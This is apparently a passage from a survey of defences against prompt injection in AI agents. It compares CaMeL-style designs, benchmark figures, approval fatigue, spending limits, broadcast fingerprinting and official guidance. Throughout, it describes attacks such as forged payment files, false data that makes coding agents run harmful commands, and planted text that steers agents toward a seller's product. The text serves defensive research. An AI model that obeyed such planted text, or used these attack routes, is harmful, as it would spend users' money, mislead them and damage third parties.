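In these tests, rules blocked every attack on FIDES and CaMeL, but FIDES completed only half of the ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1 and no rules, FIDES was only about six percentage points behind an ordinary agent.

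CaMeL's fixed program stopped most of the attacks. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so the attack normally failed before any rule applied. The rules stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The benchmark likely understates the rules' value, because its attacks were not designed against CaMeL. An attacker who knew that the program was fixed would target the values inside it, where the rules matter most.

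The perfect scores also depend on correct tags. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but the developer of a real system doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The rules made many of the lost tasks impossible. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants a stranger's text to determine a payment. Randori recovers some of these tasks by letting its planner decide which untrusted values to accept before it sees any outside data. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this permission. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file directed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Rules about data sources cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same place.

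### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter could lose track of where a value came from in some programs. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it can't make this class of mistake. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. If a rule requires the user to approve a deposit, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the payment, perhaps after booking the table. CaMeLoT would detect it before any step runs and have the planner repair the program.

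CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines teams in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks to specialists. A specialist treats the coordinator's request like a user's, so any outside text in the request gains the user's authority. The paper's version, multi-CaMeL, sends outside data through a separate channel that the specialist's planner can't read.

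In tests on a team version of AgentDojo with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these tests can't show how much CaMeL would help a strong model against better attacks.

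On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channel lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. Most failures occurred because the planner had fixed its plan before seeing the data. For example, an agent might read on a restaurant's page that groups of four must book by telephone. An ordinary agent could then change its approach, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already included that possibility.

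*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It restricts what the planner may ask the reading model and uses redundant checks instead of rules about data, so an attacker may still be able to manipulate the values the agent uses.

### False data and slanted advice

A CaMeL agent will book the table at the wrong time if the restaurant's page gives the wrong time. The user asked for whatever time the page gave, so the booking breaks no rule. An attacker can also influence which part of a program runs. If the planner has written one step for an open restaurant and another for a closed one, a false closure notice makes the program run the second. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a breach, because the attacker only chooses among steps that the user's request had already produced.

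In July 2026, Choi and colleagues showed that false data can cause serious harm even when an agent follows no injected instructions. They used the term "agent data injection" for attacks in which a model mistakes text from an untrusted source for reliable data. Their attacks made browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click on things the attacker had chosen, and made the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run harmful commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

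In Choi and colleagues' tests of agents with leading defenses, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Most of these defenses separate instructions from data, which doesn't help when one piece of data passes for another. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents must also keep trusted and untrusted data apart. Tags on individual fields could do this in principle, because a model that misreads an email can't change the tag that ordinary software has put on the email's text. The tag protects the user only if a rule checks it before the agent acts.

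Slanted advice, like the recipe site's promotion of a pan, is harder still to block because it needs no special permission. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a seller who controls only the content about its own product and knows nothing about the user. The seller used planted text to ask the agent to favor the product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user and offer help with the next step. The agent didn't have to reveal anything private to the seller.

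With GPT-5 as the assistant, this raised the share of users who chose the product by 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. Language models played all the users, so the figures don't measure how real people would respond. The product always met the user's basic requirements, though it was sometimes worse than its rivals. A request for confirmation would not have helped these users, because they made the final choice themselves, based on the agent's slanted reasons.

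These designs also assume that the user's message and the tools are trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the first message as one of CaMeL's gaps. CaMeL's planner would therefore not stop the summary buttons that Microsoft found, or a malicious skill that the agent treats as part of its trusted instructions.

### The cost of asking people

Confirmation protects users only if they read the request, but an agent that asks before every consequential step asks very often. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, browser agents doing WASP's ordinary tasks, such as posting one comment, needed an average of between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task. Most of these approvals were for routine clicks and typing.

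Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without careful thought. The evidence for this comes largely from other settings. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* cites studies from 2011 and 2016, well before today's agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says a significant body of research shows that how well approval works depends on workload, familiarity, time and screen design. It adds that an agent whose owner approves everything is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest.

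A company can measure how well its own staff catch an agent's wrong proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests inserting harmless but wrong proposals among the real ones, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests recording how quickly reviewers approve proposals and how often they refuse them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) predicts that when an agent takes many actions, checking a sample of them within fixed limits will catch more errors than approving each one. Nobody has tested this prediction in the form the paper proposes.

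Tags can reduce the number of approval requests, because the software needs approval only for actions that break a rule. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. FIDES's successor, Prudentia, which gives the planner the rules so that the planner can avoid breaking them, completed 59% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 24% for the agent that always asked.

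Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This spares the user nine interruptions, but that one decision matters much more, because a user who overlooks an eleventh job planted by an attacker has approved that too. The experiments were run on the assumption that people would always stop an attack, so they measure how often agents ask for approval but not how well people respond.

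Human approval is a useful check when many agents make the same mistake. If thousands of agents read the same page, their requests for approval go to thousands of different people, and some will refuse even if every agent has been misled. But the requests will be similar, and one that looks reasonable, such as a $3 license fee, may persuade most people.

### Limits when many agents fail together

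A hard limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Take the earlier example of 5,000 agents that read one page, a fifth of which can make payments. The loss depends on how many of those 1,000 agents obey and on how much each can spend:

| Most that each agent can pay | Obedience rate | Average loss | Loss if all 1,000 obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.6% | $12,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $2,000 | 0.06% | $1,200 | $2,000,000 |
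| $20 | 0.6% | $120 | $20,000 |

Training that lowers the obedience rate makes the worst case less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if it happens. A lower limit reduces the average loss and the worst-case loss in the same proportion. The difference matters little for a single user, who loses either nothing or one payment. It matters much more to a company whose agents all run on the same model, because its losses may all occur at once.

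The limit has to cover everything an agent does over some period, because a limit of $20 per payment still allows 100 payments of $20. Software that the model can't change has to enforce the limit, and all the agents share that software. If the interpreter mislabels a value in one agent, it will do the same in every copy that runs the same program, so one error could remove the protection from all of them at once. Computer-checked proofs like those of Garby and colleagues are therefore more valuable for a product with millions of users than for a single agent.

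Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm when many agents take them at once. A limit of one restaurant booking per user protects each user's money, but it doesn't protect a restaurant with 40 tables if a false notice of a free dinner leads 5,000 agents to book there for the same evening.

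## Defenses at the shared source and across many agents

A limit on each agent can't protect the restaurant from 5,000 bookings, but a company that runs many of those agents could detect that they are all acting on the same notice. The attacker in a broadcast injection benefits from reaching every reader with one artifact, but this also helps defenders, because whoever identifies the artifact first can protect its later readers. Amazon built this kind of defense for its Alexa speakers, which television programs had been waking by accident.

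### How Amazon recognizes a broadcast

An advertisement that says "Alexa" sounds almost the same in every living room, while no two people say the word in exactly the same way. Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, published before the 2019 Super Bowl, explains how Amazon's software uses this difference by computing an acoustic fingerprint, a short summary that identifies a particular recording.

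The software divides the sound into overlapping time windows and frequency bands and measures the energy in each, which gives a grid of numbers. It moves through the grid in blocks of two by two, adds and subtracts the four values, and keeps only the sign of the result. For a block with energies a and b in one window and c and d in the next, the result could be

(a − b) − (c − d).

Each block supplies one bit of the fingerprint. Loudspeakers and echoes change the energies but reverse relatively few of the signs. Two separate utterances of "Alexa" differ in about half their bits, as random sequences would, so two sounds that differ in clearly fewer bits come from the same recording.

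Noise flips more bits, so a noisy recording needs a longer fingerprint. If a fingerprint's n bits were independent, the share that differs between unrelated recordings would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 50%/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 bits and 1 point for 2,500. A noisy copy that differs from the original in 40% of its bits would be hard to tell from an unrelated sound with 100 bits, but easy with 2,500.

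Amazon compares fingerprints at several stages:

| Where | What the software compares the sound with | What it can recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Most Echo speakers | A small set of commercials likely to be on air | Known advertisements, before the device wakes |
| Amazon's servers | A large set of commercials and other media | Known recordings, including the words after "Alexa" |
| Amazon's servers | A fraction of the requests arriving at about the same time | Unknown broadcasts, if at least two other customers' requests match |
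| Amazon's servers | A small store of newly discovered fingerprints | Later repeats of a broadcast, even from a single home |

By the time the servers find a match, the device has already woken, and it quickly turns off again. In Quartz's *Alexa will sleep through Amazon's Super Bowl ad by design*, Amazon acknowledges that the method "isn't perfect". Fortune (2018) reports Amazon's claim that the method keeps 80 to 90% of devices from responding to a broadcast Amazon did not expect. At those rates, a talk show that woke a million devices would still get a response from 100,000 to 200,000 of them.

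The method should work better for large broadcasts than for small ones. Suppose the servers compared each request with 1% of the others (Amazon doesn't give the real share). If a national program woke 1,000 devices, each request would average ten matches and would almost certainly reach the required two. If a local station woke 100, each request would average one match and would reach two only about 26% of the time.

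*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), an independent study of smart speakers, found that a first-generation Echo held only 50 fingerprints because of its limited processor. About 40 new ones arrived each week, mostly for Amazon's own advertisements. The speaker also reported matches with commercials that were not in its database, which casts doubt on the method's reliability. It regularly uploaded its matches to Amazon, and the researchers warned that the company could use them to work out what a household watches.

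### Why matching text is harder

Amazon can treat identical audio from three homes as suspicious because real owners never produce it. But thousands of agents normally read identical text on any popular page, so someone has to judge whether that text is an injection. Software can then find copies of it with little computation, just as an Echo recognizes a known commercial.

A list of known texts would catch most of the crude instructions on the web today, because nearly all those Khodayari and colleagues found were copies of a few dozen templates. But an acoustic fingerprint doesn't match a second recording of the same sentence, and a text fingerprint may not match a paraphrase. David C advises caution about filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

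Agents' actions may be a closer counterpart to Alexa's simultaneous requests. Any agent that fell for the fake documentation page in Zscaler's report would have sent a small payment to the attacker's wallet. One user might overlook a $3 charge, but a company that handled payments for many agents could see unrelated users paying the same unknown recipient and hold the later payments. Amazon's results are for sound, so they don't show how well this would work. David C recommends logging what agents read and do, and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

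### Scanning and removing shared pages

Search engines and companies that deliver web pages can check a page once for all its readers, so they can use a larger model than an agent could run on every visit and have people review doubtful cases. Google says it can neutralize threats before they affect users. Its search of Common Crawl shows that scanning is practical, but the search covered archived pages, and Google does not report how many pages it blocked or removed from its results.

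Social networks, code hosts and package registries can delete what their users upload, while a search engine can only stop showing a page. In either case, acting sooner reduces the number of agents exposed. If 100 agents a day read a page, removing it after two days instead of 50 reduces its readers from 5,000 to 200. With an ordinary broadcast injection, each day of delay exposes about the same number of additional agents.

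Delay does more harm when an injection spreads itself. In the model by Gu and colleagues, the injection dies out if β ≤ 2γ, where β is the chance that a carrier passes it on in a chat and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. In the earlier example with β = 0.6, the injection dies out only if carriers lose it within about three rounds on average. A filter that blocked half of the transfers would lower β to 0.3 and double that time.

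If nobody removes anything for the first ten rounds, the number of carriers grows by a factor of about e^(0.3×10), or 20, as long as carriers are still rare. If defenders then raise the removal rate γ to 0.4, the number falls by about 10% per round and takes about 30 rounds to return to its starting level. These figures assume that agents meet at random. In offices, defenders would also have to clean the shared files.

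### Deleting text that people cannot see

Software that prepares a page for a model can delete content that a human visitor would not see. Agent developers, browser companies and conversion services like Cloudflare's can all do this. This filtering would have removed most of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection.

Software that reads an image of the page already leaves out hidden text. Gemini's web service apparently reads uploaded papers this way. To do the same, a program that starts from a web page's code has to work out how the page would look, which takes more computation than removing tags.

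Deleting hidden text can remove useful content, such as labels for screen readers or the contents of a closed menu. It would also defeat checks like ICML's. Its main weakness is that an attacker can write the instruction in plain view, as in more than a third of the cases in Unit 42's data.

### Signed sources

A digital signature lets software check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Publishers would have to sign their pages and agents' software would have to check the signatures, as is already common for software updates. Signatures could help against impersonation. For example, an agent that already knew DeBank's key could recognize the fake DeBank site without comparing it to the genuine one.

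However, a valid signature doesn't make a text safe to follow. Site owners themselves plant most of the injected instructions on the web, and they could sign those pages like any others. The altered Amazon Q extension reached users as an official release, so it would probably have passed a signature check. And if a site signs a whole page, the signature also covers any comments strangers left on it.

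### Sharing reports

A company that finds an injection can protect its own agents immediately, but other companies' agents remain exposed until those companies find it too. Publishing a finding may not be enough to get a page removed, since Forcepoint's April report included a site that Unit 42 had already described in March.

Dziemian and colleagues shared their competition results more directly, giving AI companies the attacks on their own models and sending the full collection to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published only part of the collection. A detailed report helps defenders recognize an attack, but it also gives other attackers a text that works.

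CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will use data from the competition to improve its own tests, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that deceive the most robust models tend to work on weaker ones too. Reports from the company with the most robust model may therefore protect the most agents elsewhere, although that company gains least from other companies' reports.

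Official advice on reporting incidents may not cover these cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that developers of advanced agents contact affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These voluntary practices define a "control incident" as significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. That definition covers an agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative, but apparently not one that obeys a planted instruction.

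### Cloaked pages, private reading and legitimate notices

A scanner can check only the version of a page it receives, and a cloaked site may show the injection only to real agents, which it recognizes by their network addresses. A company that runs both a search engine and an agent could fetch pages through the agent's network and compare them with the versions its search engine receives. Personalized pages complicate this comparison because two visitors may legitimately receive different text. Exact matching then misses some copies of an injection, while looser matching flags more innocent pages.

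Recording content as it arrives is the surest way to learn what an agent received, but the records could reveal a user's illness or debts. Uploading only a fingerprint of each page gives limited privacy, because anyone with a copy of a public page can compute its fingerprint and match it to the upload. A company could instead send its agents a list of known injections and have them check pages locally. This protects users' privacy but doesn't alert the company to new attacks.

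Filters can also mistake legitimate notices for attacks. A filter that blocked every header written for AI systems would have been wrong on more than 99% of the sites where Signals Corps found such headers. If a filter deletes a site owner's request that AI systems stay away, the owner loses a way to refuse them, but if the request reaches the model, the model may follow it in ways the user doesn't want.

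If these notices were in a fixed format, such as robots.txt, ordinary software could read them and act on them before the model sees the page. Site owners would then have less reason to hide instructions in their pages, but only if agents reliably followed the notices, and many web agents don't.

### Using different models and tools

If a company's agents all run on one model, one text can affect them all, so it may seem safer to divide them among several models. Take 5,000 agents that read the same page, with an obedience rate of 0.6% for every model. Suppose that agents on the same model always respond alike and that different models respond independently:

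| Number of models | Chance that at least one model obeys | Agents affected per model that obeys | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 5,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 1,250 | 30 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 500 | 30 |

Using more models makes failures smaller but more frequent, and leaves the average total loss unchanged. This is worthwhile if the company could survive losses from 500 agents but not from 5,000.

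Real models differ in how well they resist attacks, and they often fail on the same ones. In the competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moving half of a company's agents from Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise the average rate to 4.5%, nine times as high. It would also give limited protection in the worst case, because texts that worked on Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. Models from one company may offer even less variety. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, one prompt succeeded between 45% and 58% of the time on three Google models.

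A company with access to one clearly stronger model is therefore probably better off using it everywhere and limiting what each agent can do. Using several different models is more useful against altered pictures and recordings, which rarely work on models they weren't designed to attack. A second model could also review important actions. This might stop some attacks that get past the first model, since the texts that deceived Opus 4.5 failed on each of the other models in 19% to 56% of attempts. However, the competition tested those models as agents, not as reviewers.

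Extra models and tools also cost money to test and maintain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that every component gives attackers another possible way in.

### Official advice

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model and should use ordinary software to limit the damage it can do. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

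OWASP, an organization that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. The ranking helps developers decide what to consider first, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

The joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May lists web search as a route for indirect injection. It tells organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. That advice is hard to reconcile with personal agents that already read their users' email and make purchases, although it is meant for organizations, not consumers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds a warning from the British agency's summary that agents may act faster than people can review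 their actions.

CAISI calls these attacks "agent hijacking". NIST concluded from its early experiments that tests must adapt as attackers do. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that CAISI began leading a standards program in February. According to ExecutiveGov, the program's priorities are industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

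Common terms would also make companies' reports easier to combine. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST published in November, proposes a shared vocabulary that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things.

### Who is responsible when an agent obeys

Security advice doesn't settle who must pay for the damage when an agent follows instructions on a stranger's web page. Academic conferences and journals can at least punish authors who hide instructions in their papers.

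Outside publishing, the person who plants a fraudulent instruction is the obvious one to blame but may be impossible to find, and a $3 loss is rarely worth pursuing. Blame could also fall on the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the organization that uses it or the individual user. A developer can retrain a model whose weakness affects every customer, but may not control which tools those customers connect to it. An individual user usually can't inspect what the agent reads.

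David C's advice implies that the organization using an agent should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when the organization chooses the agent's permissions, because it can then limit the loss even if the model fails. With a consumer product such as Muse, one company builds both the model and the agent, so it has more control than any user, even though users decide which accounts to connect.

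Any claim also depends on showing what happened. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an attacker misuses a trusted purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity. An investigator could not identify an injection from payment logs alone. They would need the copy of the page that the agent received, because the page may have changed since then or the server may have shown it only to agents.
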